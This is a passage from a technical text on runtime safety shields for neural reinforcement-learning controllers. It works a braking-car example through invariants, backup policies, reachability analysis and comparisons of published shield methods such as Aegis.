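| ReachECO, given the unrecoverable states | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, given only the unsafe set | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining guided by the verifier BBReach | yes | 25 s | 97% |
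| Retraining guided by the verifier NCubeV | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Retraining on simulated runs with STLGym | no | 47 s | 41% |

Both verifier-guided retraining methods also had the unrecoverable states, so the first row is the fair comparison for them. NCubeV and STLGym worked on ordinary ReLU networks instead of cell-based policies, so those two comparisons are less direct. Even so, local repair clearly preserves more of the original behaviour. The mean reward of the five repaired policies also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

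On the spacecraft docking task, the policy with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The small car example discussed earlier, which had 39 repaired regions, took 42 seconds.

The search becomes slow when a mistake occurs long before the crash. In a smaller version of the cruise-control test, ReachECO took 163 seconds when it did not record unrecoverable regions, 29 seconds when it learned them during the search, and 3 seconds when it had them from the start. In the full-size version, ReachECO had to look at least 11 steps ahead. This was infeasible with 11 candidate actions, so in the run without prior knowledge Kresse and colleagues let it consider only full braking. That shortcut requires knowing which action is safe, which is obvious for a car following another but much less so for a quadrotor.

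ReachECO also requires a policy that uses one fixed action per cell, so anyone with a conventional neural policy would first have to train a replacement in that form. The method of Zhu and colleagues only needs to query the existing network for its actions.

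## How a shield combines the original and the backup policy

A verified backup policy could simply replace the original one, but the system would then lose whatever the original policy does better. A shield leaves the original policy in control except where its next action would lead outside the proof. It needs the original policy π, the backup policy P, the invariant I that belongs to P, and the transition rule. At each time step, the shield of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

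1. Take the action that π chooses in the current state s, and predict the next state s′.
2. If s′ is in I, let the action through.
3. If s′ is not in I, use the action that P chooses in s instead.

The shield tests the predicted state because testing the current one would be too late. The car at (15, 5) is inside the invariant x ≥ v(v − 1)/2, but accelerating from there leads to (9, 6), where no policy can avoid the wall. Predicting one step ahead is enough because the backup policy keeps the system safe indefinitely from every state in I. The shield may still refuse a harmless action, since a state outside I may be safe even though it hasn't been proven safe.

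### Why the shielded system stays safe

The proof is a short induction, which Clement and colleagues write out for their own shield. Suppose the state at time t is in I. There are two cases:

- The shield lets the original action through. It does this only if the predicted state is in I, so if the prediction is right, the next state is in I.
- The shield uses the backup action. Under P no step leads out of I, so the next state is in I.

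If the first state is in I, it follows that every later state is too, and I contains no unsafe state.

The first of the argument's three premises is that the system starts inside I. If the car starts outside I, at (9, 6) for example, the shield can only brake, and the car still hits the wall.

The second is that the prediction is right. If there is a disturbance, the shield has to check that every state the disturbance could lead to is in I.

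The third premise is that a verifier has proved I for this backup policy on the same model of the environment. Suppose the car's invariant stays the same but the backup policy coasts instead of braking. At (15, 5) the shield blocks acceleration and the car coasts to (10, 5), which is just inside the invariant. The shield blocks acceleration again and the car coasts to (5, 5), from which it can't stop in time. A pendulum heavier than the one in the model can violate both the second and the third premise.

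None of the premises concerns the original policy. The proof for a related shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) likewise holds even when the learned policy is an arbitrary neural network. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the unverified controller could also be a human pilot. A developer can therefore retrain or enlarge the network without repeating the proof, as long as the environment and the user's two sets stay the same. The backup policy, the check and the switch do need verification, but they are much smaller than the network. If the network is so bad that the shield rejects all its actions, the system behaves as it would under the backup policy.

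### The car with a shield

Without a shield, the car crashes from (20, 4) after five steps. The table shows the same start with braking as the backup policy. The fourth column gives the distance that the invariant requires at the predicted speed.

| State | Original action | Predicted state | Distance required | Shield's decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 4) | accelerate | (15, 5) | 10 | allow | (15, 5) |
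| (15, 5) | accelerate | (9, 6) | 15 | brake | (11, 4) |
| (11, 4) | accelerate | (6, 5) | 10 | brake | (8, 3) |
| (8, 3) | brake | (6, 2) | 1 | allow | (6, 2) |
| (6, 2) | brake | (5, 1) | 0 | allow | (5, 1) |
| (5, 1) | brake | (5, 0) | 0 | allow | (5, 0) |

The car stops five metres from the wall after two interventions. Under the backup policy alone, it would have stopped 14 metres away, so the shield lets the original policy drive the car nine metres closer.

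Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare shields by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a shield leaves the original action unchanged. For the car at a speed of 4, this set contains distances to the wall of 6 to 9 metres and of 15 metres or more. The shield intervenes only from 10 to 14 metres, where the original policy still accelerates although the car is too close to the wall to do so safely. From 6 to 9 metres, the original policy brakes without the shield's help.

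### Backup programs with several policies

When the backup program has several policies, I is the union of their invariants. After rejecting an action, the shield selects a policy based on the current state s, as the backup program would on its own. It can't use the predicted state s′ for this, because s′ lies in none of the invariants.

A backup program with n policies can switch between them at most n − 1 times when it runs alone. This limit no longer holds under a shield, because the network may move the system back and forth between invariants. Safety doesn't depend on the limit, since the induction only requires each step to be safe.

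Zhu and colleagues' program for the Duffing oscillator ends with an instruction to abort if the state lies in no invariant. This instruction never runs in a shielded system that meets the three premises. If it runs, at least one premise is false, so it would make sense to connect the instruction to an alarm.

### Other ways to hand over control

Pairing a complex controller with a simple, trusted one predates neural policies. Crenshaw (2008) describes Lui Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001 as a switch between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in the traditional version keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues add a way to return control to the neural controller, which they also retrain while the system runs.

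The shield of Zhu and colleagues decides again at every step, so control can return to the original policy immediately. From (25, 6), for instance, the shield makes the car brake twice and then lets it accelerate from (16, 4) to (11, 5). A traditional Simplex controller would keep braking until the car stopped ten metres from the wall.

A shield can also work without a formula for the whole invariant. In model predictive shielding, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the user supplies a small terminal set that the backup policy never leaves, such as the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. At each step, the shield simulates one step of the original policy followed by a fixed number of steps of the backup policy. It allows the original action only if this simulated run avoids the unsafe set and ends in the terminal set. If it refuses the next action, it can switch to the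 backup policy, which safely reached the terminal set from this same state in the previous simulation.

For the car, simulating six braking steps gives the same decisions as the table. With four steps, the shield would refuse even the first acceleration to (15, 5), because the car needs five steps to stop from a speed of 5. A longer simulation lets the shield operate from more states but takes more computation before every action.

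*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can fully replace proving the backup controller safe in advance, so the backup can be a neural network or another controller that is hard to verify. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

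All these designs choose between the original action and the backup action. A backup control barrier function, another method that Kim and colleagues review, can return an action that is neither of these. It uses the backup policy only to define the safe set, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the original that satisfies the safety constraints.

A crude version for the car would choose the action nearest to the original one that keeps the car in the invariant. At (15, 5) it would hold the speed instead of braking, which leads to (10, 5). The car then has to brake, and it passes through (6, 4), (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) before it stops at (0, 0), touching the wall. This is safe by the user's definition but leaves no room for error. The actual method constrains how fast the safety margin may shrink, so it would start to slow the car earlier.

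### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on fifteen simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables. They ran each system 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds per run. In seven systems the network never failed, and the shield never intervened. The table gives the results for the other eight. Its last two columns show the average number of steps to reach a steady state, first with the shielded network and then with the backup policy alone.

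| System | Variables | Failed runs without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
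| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented all the failures. For the pendulum, 65 interventions in five million steps prevented 60 failed runs. Some other systems needed far more interventions per prevented failure. In the 8-car platoon, the network often proposes another unsafe action immediately after a correction, as in the car example at (15, 5) and (11, 4). The shield must then keep intervening until the platoon reaches states that the network can handle. Zhu and colleagues report that every state in which this shield intervened was unsafe.

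The oscillator's network performed poorly. It failed in more than a third of the runs and often moved the system back and forth across the safety limit. The shield intervened about 94 times per run, or in almost 2 per cent of all steps. Zhu and colleagues judged 74 per cent of these interventions effective, while the rest prevented nothing.

They attribute the 21 per cent increase in running time to the number of interventions, but evaluating the certificate is a more likely cause. A polynomial of degree 4 in 18 variables can have 7,315 coefficients, and the shield evaluates it at every step, whether or not it intervenes. An intervention adds little computation, because by then the shield has already evaluated the network and the certificate, and the backup action is only a weighted sum of 18 numbers. The 8-car platoon's certificate has about two thirds as many coefficients, but its network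 has roughly six times as many weights as the oscillator's, so the check adds proportionally less to the running time. Running time also rose by between 2 and 9 per cent in the seven systems without interventions, which supports this explanation.

### Is the network still worth keeping?

The shielded network reached a steady state in fewer steps than the backup policy in all fifteen systems, which is a reason to keep the network, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The backup policy took 3.5 times as many steps in self-driving and 2.8 times as many for the cart-pole. In data-centre cooling, where the network never failed, the backup policy took 40.1 steps and the shielded network took 14.6. For a DC motor, the backup policy took 12.2 steps and the shielded network 11.9, so a user might reasonably prefer the backup policy alone, which is easier to understand and needs no shield. Zhu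 and colleagues also say that the backup policy takes at least twice as long for the oscillator, but their own figures give a factor of about 1.6.

These figures don't show how much the shield reduces performance, because the comparison has no column for the network without a shield. Where the shield never intervened, it must have added no steps. For the oscillator it could have added considerably more, although the unshielded network would be an odd baseline there because it fails so often.

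The number of steps to a steady state also doesn't measure qualities such as fuel use or comfort. A shield that switches suddenly between two policies might make the ride less comfortable even if the car settles quickly.

### New shields for changed environments

When the environment changes, the old shield's guarantee no longer holds because it was based on assumptions about the original environment. Zhu and colleagues tested this situation using larger networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons. They changed the environment after training and, without retraining the networks, synthesised a new backup policy and invariant for each case.

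| Change | Failed runs without shield | Synthesis time | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 2.91% |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 8.11% |
| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 6.53% |
| Self-driving with an added obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 8.42% |

The first three changes affect the transition rule, while the obstacle adds states to the unsafe set. A single linear policy was enough in all four cases, and the new shields prevented the failures.

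The heavier pendulum needed about nine interventions per run. In the self-driving task, the shield intervened about 108 times per run, or in 2 per cent of the steps, presumably because the network had been trained without the obstacle and kept steering towards it. A shield can make such a network safe, but it doesn't train the network to drive around obstacles. If interventions stay this frequent, retraining is probably worthwhile, and the new shield can protect the system in the meantime.

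Synthesis was faster than the original training in every case, but this comparison may be somewhat unfair because a developer could retrain from the existing weights instead of from scratch. In practice, someone also has to notice and measure the extra 0.3 kg before a new shield can help.

### What simulation adds to a proof

If a simulator uses the same transition rule as the proof, a correctly programmed shield can't fail in it. A thousand shielded runs without a failure therefore add almost nothing to the proof. They still help test the software, because a wrong sign or a coefficient rounded to too few decimals could make the shield in the code differ from the one in the proof.

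Simulation also measures things the proof doesn't cover, such as the number of interventions, the extra running time and the loss of performance. For example, the proofs for the pendulum and the oscillator have the same form, but only the experiments show that one network needed 65 interventions and the other 93,703. Running a network without its shield also shows whether it needs one.

Running the shield in a simulator that differs from the verified model can also test the premises. Clement and colleagues verified their RoboRacer shield on a simplified linear model, then tested it in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and errors in the perceived corridor and heading. To allow for the delay, the shield predicts where the car will be when the command takes effect and checks from that state.

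If this predicted state is outside the certified region, the car brakes. This rule applies exactly where the first premise fails, so the proof doesn't cover it. The shielded car's five runs without a collision are therefore evidence about the shield and emergency braking combined. They are encouraging but few, because a car that crashed in 45 per cent of its runs would still get through five in a row about one time in twenty. The same certificate worked on a physical car, which drove around six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

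## Unnecessary interventions and the largest safe set

Permissiveness is how much freedom a shield leaves the original policy while keeping the system safe. An intervention is unnecessary if the original action would have led to a recoverable state, because the shield could have allowed that action and still prevented a crash later. If there is a disturbance, the intervention is unnecessary only if every state the action could lead to is recoverable.

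A small invariant causes unnecessary interventions. At speeds up to 6, a car in the set x ≥ 5v stays in it when it brakes. One braking step from speed v leaves at least 5v − (v − 1) = 4v + 1 metres, and the new speed requires 5(v − 1) = 5v − 5 metres, which is no more than 4v + 1 when v ≤ 6. The set also contains no unsafe state, but it excludes part of S0 because a speed of 5 requires 25 metres. It is therefore an invariant only if the user limits the starting speed to 4.

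The start (20, 4) lies in this set and in the larger one, x ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The original policy accelerates from there to (15, 5). The larger set requires 10 metres at speed 5, so the shield allows the action. The smaller set requires 25 metres, so the shield brakes. With the smaller set, the car passes through

(20, 4), (17, 3), (15, 2), (14, 1), (12, 2), (11, 1), (11, 0), (10, 1), (10, 0), (9, 1), (9, 0).

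The shield intervenes six times in ten steps, and the car starts and stops repeatedly before coming to rest nine metres from the wall. All six interventions are unnecessary, since the car could still have braked in time from each state the shield blocked. With the larger set, the shield intervenes only twice, to block (9, 6) and (6, 5). Both interventions are necessary because these states are unrecoverable.

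### Computing the largest controlled invariant set

A shield makes no unnecessary interventions if its set contains every recoverable state. This is the largest controlled invariant set outside Su, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also calls the viability kernel or the maximal safe set. A simple procedure computes it:

1. Start with all states outside Su.
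2. Remove every state in which no action keeps the system inside the current set, whatever the disturbance.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

For the car, the first set is x ≥ 0. At speed 6 the best action is to brake, which uses up five metres, so the first round removes all states at that speed with x below 5. Braking leads to speed 5, where the first round raised the minimum to 4. The second round therefore requires 5 + 4 = 9 metres at speed 6. The table gives the least distance left in the set after each round.

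| Round | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 | v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the car can avoid the wall for at least k steps. The last row gives the stopping distance v(v − 1)/2, and further rounds do not change these values at these speeds.

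The procedure never removes a state that belongs to a controlled invariant set outside Su. The first set contains every such invariant set. From each state in an invariant set, some action keeps the system in that set and therefore in the current set, so no round removes the state. When the removals stop, the remaining states form a controlled invariant set, which is the largest one outside Su because it contains all the others. As a backup policy, the shield can use any action that keeps the system in this set.

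The procedure must stop if there are finitely many states, since every round before the last removes at least one, but it may run forever otherwise. For example, the car needs v − 1 rounds at speed v, so no finite number of rounds is enough for all speeds if its speed has no limit.

### Safety games on finite models

For a finite model, this computation means solving a safety game. One player chooses the actions, and the other chooses the disturbance and tries to force the system into the unsafe set Su. The states from which the first player can always prevent this form the winning region, which is the largest controlled invariant set. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds shields from the maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows, in each state of the winning region, every action that is certain to keep the system in the region.

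A pre-shield gives the policy the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the policy's chosen action if it is not on the list. The shield of Zhu and colleagues is a post-shield, but it uses an invariant that may be smaller than the winning region.

In the classical case, Cano and colleagues' time bound for their method is proportional to |S|²·|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If the car's distance ranges from 0 to 100 and its speed from 0 to 6, there are 707 states and the bound is about 1.5 million operations. Six variables with 100 values each give a trillion states, which is too many even to list. The TempestPy software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* still stores every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. The user can reduce the number of states by leaving out details that do not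 affect safety, but this takes skill.

TempestPy also handles random events. For each state and action, it computes the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. In one test, agents had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 rarely entered the lava and soon earned high rewards, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training.

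When safety must be certain, there is always a single largest safe set, because the union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. There may be no single most permissive shield when the user instead limits the total probability of a crash. Suppose a coin toss sends the system to state A or state B, each with a safe action and a risky one that crashes 8 per cent of the time. If the overall limit is 5 per cent, the shield can allow the risky action in A or in B, with a total risk of 4 per cent, but not in both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) calls a shield saturated if it cannot allow anything more without breaking the limit, and shows that there are generally many such shields. The user then has to decide where freedom to act is most useful. Saturated shields may also have to store many histories, because the risk they can still allow depends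 on what has already happened.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A pendulum or a real car has continuous states, so a program cannot remove them one at a time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the set with a value function V. As before, h(s) is at most 0 exactly when s is safe. The RoboRacer certificate used the value under a fixed backup controller, whereas the full theory assumes the best action at every step:

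V(s) = max( h(s), min over a of V(s′) )

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this the safety Bellman equation in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* and write it with the opposite sign. V(s) is the worst value of h that the system reaches from s under the best actions. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set outside Su.

A program can start with V = h and apply the equation repeatedly. For the car, with h = −x, V at speed 6 goes from −x to 5 − x, 9 − x, 12 − x, 14 − x and finally 15 − x. These match the bounds in the table, but V also shows how many metres the car has to spare.

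In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation, and a solver approximates its solution on a grid of states. If there is a disturbance, the solver always uses the value that is worst for safety. Wang and colleagues give the example of a small car on a race track. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. At each speed, the safe positions form a band along the track. The band shrinks away from the edges of the track as the speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

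The resulting shield overrides the original policy only when the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. Wang and colleagues call this the least restrictive approach but warn that frequent switching at the boundary can make the motion jerky.

The main limit is the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports that grids are practical only up to about five or six variables, and that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Newer software is much faster on the smallest problems. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, using 51 grid points per variable. With four variables, solving took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 222 milliseconds with 51. A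 robot that acts 30 times a second has 33 milliseconds per step, so with four variables it could recompute the safe set at every step only on the coarser grid.

Weekly and Bayen stress that the number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A fifth variable with 51 points would multiply the number of cells by 51. They also advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, because the faster arithmetic changed the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of the cells in the four-variable problems.

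Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate value functions for problems with up to 80 variables and apply their method to a model car racing task with more than 16,000 input values. A learned value function may still be wrong in places, so it needs the same kind of proof as a learned certificate. The verifiers discussed earlier succeeded only on systems with at most nine variables, except for monotone systems. For larger systems, a developer can currently learn an approximation of the largest safe set but usually cannot prove that it is safe.

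### Looking ahead from the current state

A shield only has to check whether the next state is recoverable, and it can often do this without computing the whole set of recoverable states. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates the backup policy from the next state. Wang and colleagues describe such methods as implicit certificates, because the safe set is defined only by which states pass the simulated test.

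The backup policy limits how large this implicit set can become, however long the simulation runs. For the car, a long enough simulation identifies every recoverable state, because braking is always the best way to avoid the wall. If the car could also steer, it might be able to swerve around an obstacle when it was too late to brake. A shield that simulates only braking would treat that state as unrecoverable and intervene unnecessarily. Adding a second backup policy that swerves would enlarge the set but require a second simulation before every action.

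Simulation does not require a grid, so look-ahead shields can handle many more variables than Hamilton-Jacobi solvers. If the disturbance can take many values, however, the shield must compute a reachable set, because a single simulated run is not enough.

Fewer interventions do not always mean better behaviour. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe set or stuck before it reaches its goal. Their shield predicts which states the robot could reach in the next N steps under the learned policy. If all of them are safe, the policy continues. Otherwise, the shield simulates many short sequences of safe actions and updates a temporary copy of the policy's estimates of future reward. It then normally takes the safe action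 with the highest updated estimate.

This shield may replace a harmless action that leads towards a dead end. By the definition above, this intervention is unnecessary, but it can help the robot complete its task. In grid worlds, Jin and colleagues found that even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path. The method requires a finite number of states and a safety controller supplied in advance, so it improves the choice among safe actions but does not enlarge the safe set.

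### Running the shield only in suspect regions

Every shield described so far checks every action, although most actions need no correction. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier before deployment to find regions where the policy is safe without a shield.

For the car, these regions follow from the invariant x ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Below 10 metres the original policy brakes, which keeps the car in the invariant. At 10 metres or more it accelerates, and the next state is in the invariant if x is at least (v + 1)(v + 2)/2. At speeds up to 3, this bound is at most 10 metres, so the shield never needs to run. It needs to run at distances of 10 to 14 metres at speed 4, 10 to 20 at speed 5, and 15 to 27 at speed 6.

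For neural policies, Corsi and colleagues find the regions in five steps:

1. A program divides the input space and tests samples from each part, which quickly gives an approximate map of safe and unsafe regions.
2. The network verifier Marabou checks each region marked as safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in one task, into a smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
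4. A solver can simplify the description of these regions into a short formula.
5. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

In the first task, an agent moves towards a target while avoiding obstacles. The five best of more than 250 trained policies had no collisions in 100 trials each, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. A full shield prevented every collision but multiplied the computation time by 31 to 40, even though it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. With verification guidance, the shield ran in 29 to 45 per cent of the steps and multiplied the computation time by 13 to 22. The offline verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy.

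In the second task, a robot navigates without a map. The factor fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6, and for three of the five policies the shield ran in less than 4 per cent of steps. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. In both tasks they also left out the fourth step of the method, because the simplified formula was slightly slower than the full list of regions.

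The large factors are partly due to the shields, each of which encodes 1,000 logical formulas. The polynomial shields of Zhu and colleagues usually add less than 10 per cent to the running time, so there is much less time to save. Verification guidance also makes the proof depend on the network, which the proof of an ordinary shield does not. If a developer retrains the network, the old map of safe regions is no longer valid, and the verification has to start again.

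### Aegis

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, try to reduce both running time and interventions by dropping the invariant check. Their method, Aegis, compares the neural policy π with a linear backup policy P. The shield uses

P(s) if |π(s) − P(s)| > λ, and π(s) otherwise

where λ is a fixed threshold. It needs no polynomial and no prediction of the next state. Aegis builds this shield as follows:

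1. Estimate a linear model of the system by changing each state variable and action slightly and measuring the effect.
2. Calculate a linear quadratic regulator for this model as the first version of P.
3. Compute the set of all states from which P keeps the model safe forever. This is the largest invariant for P, and linear programming can find it because the model, the policy and the safety limits are all linear.
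4. If some starts in S0 lie outside this set, use them as counterexamples. Adjust the coefficients of P to increase the reward on runs from these starts, and return to step 3.
5. Choose λ by running simulations with different thresholds.

In step 4, Shi and colleagues deliberately avoid imitating the network as Zhu and colleagues do, because an unsafe network could teach P unsafe behaviour. In step 5, they use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the thresholds tried so far and uses it to select the next one. It looks for the λ that minimises

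log(F + 1) − N/(I + 1)

where F is the number of safety violations, I the number of interventions and N the number of necessary ones. They call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have occurred without it. This differs from the definition based on recoverable states. When the shield with the set x ≥ 5v refuses the first acceleration from (20, 4), it prevents a crash that the original policy would cause on its own. But the intervention isn't needed yet, because a later one would be enough.

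Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each, and repeated every experiment ten times. Neither shield allowed any violations. The table gives the other results, including the time each shield adds, in seconds.

| System | Failed runs without shield | Interventions, Zhu | Interventions, Aegis | Added time, Zhu | Added time, Aegis |
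|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 | 1.38 | 0.60 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 50 | 45 | 2.07 | 0.71 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 | 2.45 | 1.12 |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Cart-pole, larger network | 96 | 826 | 690 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
| Self-driving, 2 m limit | 35 | 147 | 127 | 2.45 | 1.82 |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 292 | 139 | 3.48 | 1.04 |
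| 4-car platoon | 7 | 18 | 17 | 5.47 | 2.16 |
| Average | 79 | 473 | 313 | 2.76 | 1.28 |

On average, Aegis added 2.2 times less running time, intervened 1.5 times less often, used 3.9 times less memory, and took 112 seconds to build a shield instead of 337. The speed advantage is consistent across the systems, since a linear formula takes less work to evaluate than a polynomial of degree 4. The reduction in interventions is less even. One cart-pole system accounts for almost two thirds of the total reduction, and the difference is small for the platoon and the shorter pendulum.

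On the longer pendulum, 166 runs failed without a shield, but Aegis prevented all failures with only 120 interventions. This is puzzling because a run without interventions is the same as an unshielded run, so preventing each failure should take at least one. Differences in the random starts are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Shi and colleagues also measured how long the systems took to reach a steady state, and they included the unshielded network, which Zhu and colleagues had left out. The average was 13.3 steps for the network alone, 23.6 with Aegis and 25.1 for the linear policy alone, so the shielded network was barely faster than its backup. It is hard to see how fewer than one intervention in every three runs could add about 10 steps to the average, and the paper does not explain it.

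### Does the Aegis threshold guarantee safety?

The proof in step 3 covers only the linear policy. In operation, the system mixes that policy with the network, and the proof does not cover the network's actions that the threshold allows. Only simulation supports the choice of λ. A thousand runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

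The formula for choosing λ can give an unsafe threshold a better score than a safe one. Suppose one threshold gives no violations and 10 per cent of its interventions are necessary, so it scores about −0.1. Another gives one violation, but 90 per cent of its interventions are necessary. With natural logarithms it scores about 0.69 − 0.9 = −0.21, which is better because lower scores are preferred. The tuned thresholds did not have this problem in the tests, but the developer should reject any threshold with a violation.

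A badly chosen threshold can lead to more failures than having no shield. When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned thresholds with random ones, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 failed, compared with 79 for the unshielded networks.

The car example shows how a threshold can pass every simulation and still be unsafe. Suppose the backup policy always brakes, with a = −1, and λ is 1. The original policy only accelerates or brakes. Acceleration differs from braking by 2, so the shield always blocks it, and the car brakes safely from every start. Suppose the developer then retrains the policy and the new version coasts. Coasting differs from braking by exactly 1, so the shield always allows it, and a car that starts at (20, 1) hits the wall. With a threshold below 1, the shield is safe for any policy but allows only braking. An invariant-based shield takes the distance to the wall into account,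 so it lets the car accelerate at 1,000 metres but stops it from coasting into the wall.

In the pendulum example from Shi and colleagues, the final linear policy violates a safety limit under the printed equations. In those equations, the angular velocity ω increases at a rate equal to the angle η. If both start at 20, which is permitted, the policy changes η only slowly, so ω passes its limit of 30 after about half a second. The printed equations probably contain an error, since the simulated pendulum had no violations. Anyone who uses the shield should repeat the check with the model and coefficients from the software.

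The developer can try to prove that a threshold λ is safe by treating the network's deviation from P as a disturbance. Whenever the shield allows the network's action, that action equals P(s) + d for some d between −λ and λ. If P maintains a single invariant for every such d, and that invariant contains S0 and excludes Su, the shield is safe with any network, as long as the model is right. For linear models, this test is a modest extension of step 3, and the largest λ that passes would be a safer choice than one tuned in simulation. For the car, the test correctly rejects λ = 1, because a disturbance of 1 turns braking into coasting.

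## Guarantees when the environment model is wrong, noisy or learned

The proof of a shield assumes that its prediction of the next state is right. On a wet road, a car travels further than the transition rule allows. Suppose that a car already moving at the start of a step may slip up to one extra metre during it, so that

x′ = x − v′ − d

with d between 0 and 1, and d = 0 if v = 0. Braking from speed v can now use up v metres instead of v − 1, so the car may need v + (v − 1) + … + 1 metres to stop. The invariant becomes

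x ≥ v(v + 1)/2.

After one braking step from a state in this set, at least v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2 metres remain, which is the minimum distance the set allows at speed v − 1. Control engineers call such a set a robust invariant, because no admissible disturbance can push the system out of it.

The set no longer contains all of S0. At speed 6 it requires 21 metres, and a car that starts at (20, 6) and slips at every step ends one metre past the wall. The user has to move the nearest start to 21 metres or lower the highest starting speed to 5.

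A robust invariant doesn't help if the shield predicts the next state without slip. From (20, 4), such a shield predicts (15, 5), which has exactly the required 15 metres, and allows the car to accelerate. With slip, the car reaches (14, 5). Braking with a full slip at every step then takes it through (9, 4), (5, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The shield has to test the worst next state, (14, 5). That state is outside the invariant, so the shield brakes. With this test and a full slip at every step, the car goes from (20, 4) through (16, 3), (11, 4), (7, 3), (4, 2) and (2, 1) and stops at (1, 0), after two interventions.

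For the car, the shield needs to check only one value of d, because a shorter distance is always worse. In most systems a disturbance can push the state in many directions, so the shield has to check a whole box or zonotope of possible next states.

A larger disturbance bound leaves the original policy less freedom, and if the bound is large enough, no invariant excludes the unsafe states. In the system x′ = 0.5x + d with d between −D and D, the interval |x| ≤ r is invariant if 0.5r + D ≤ r, which means r ≥ 2D. Suppose the unsafe set begins at |x| = 2. If D exceeds 1, enough disturbances in the same direction push the system into the unsafe set, and the user needs a stronger controller or a weaker safety claim.

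### Steps, samples, delays and sensors

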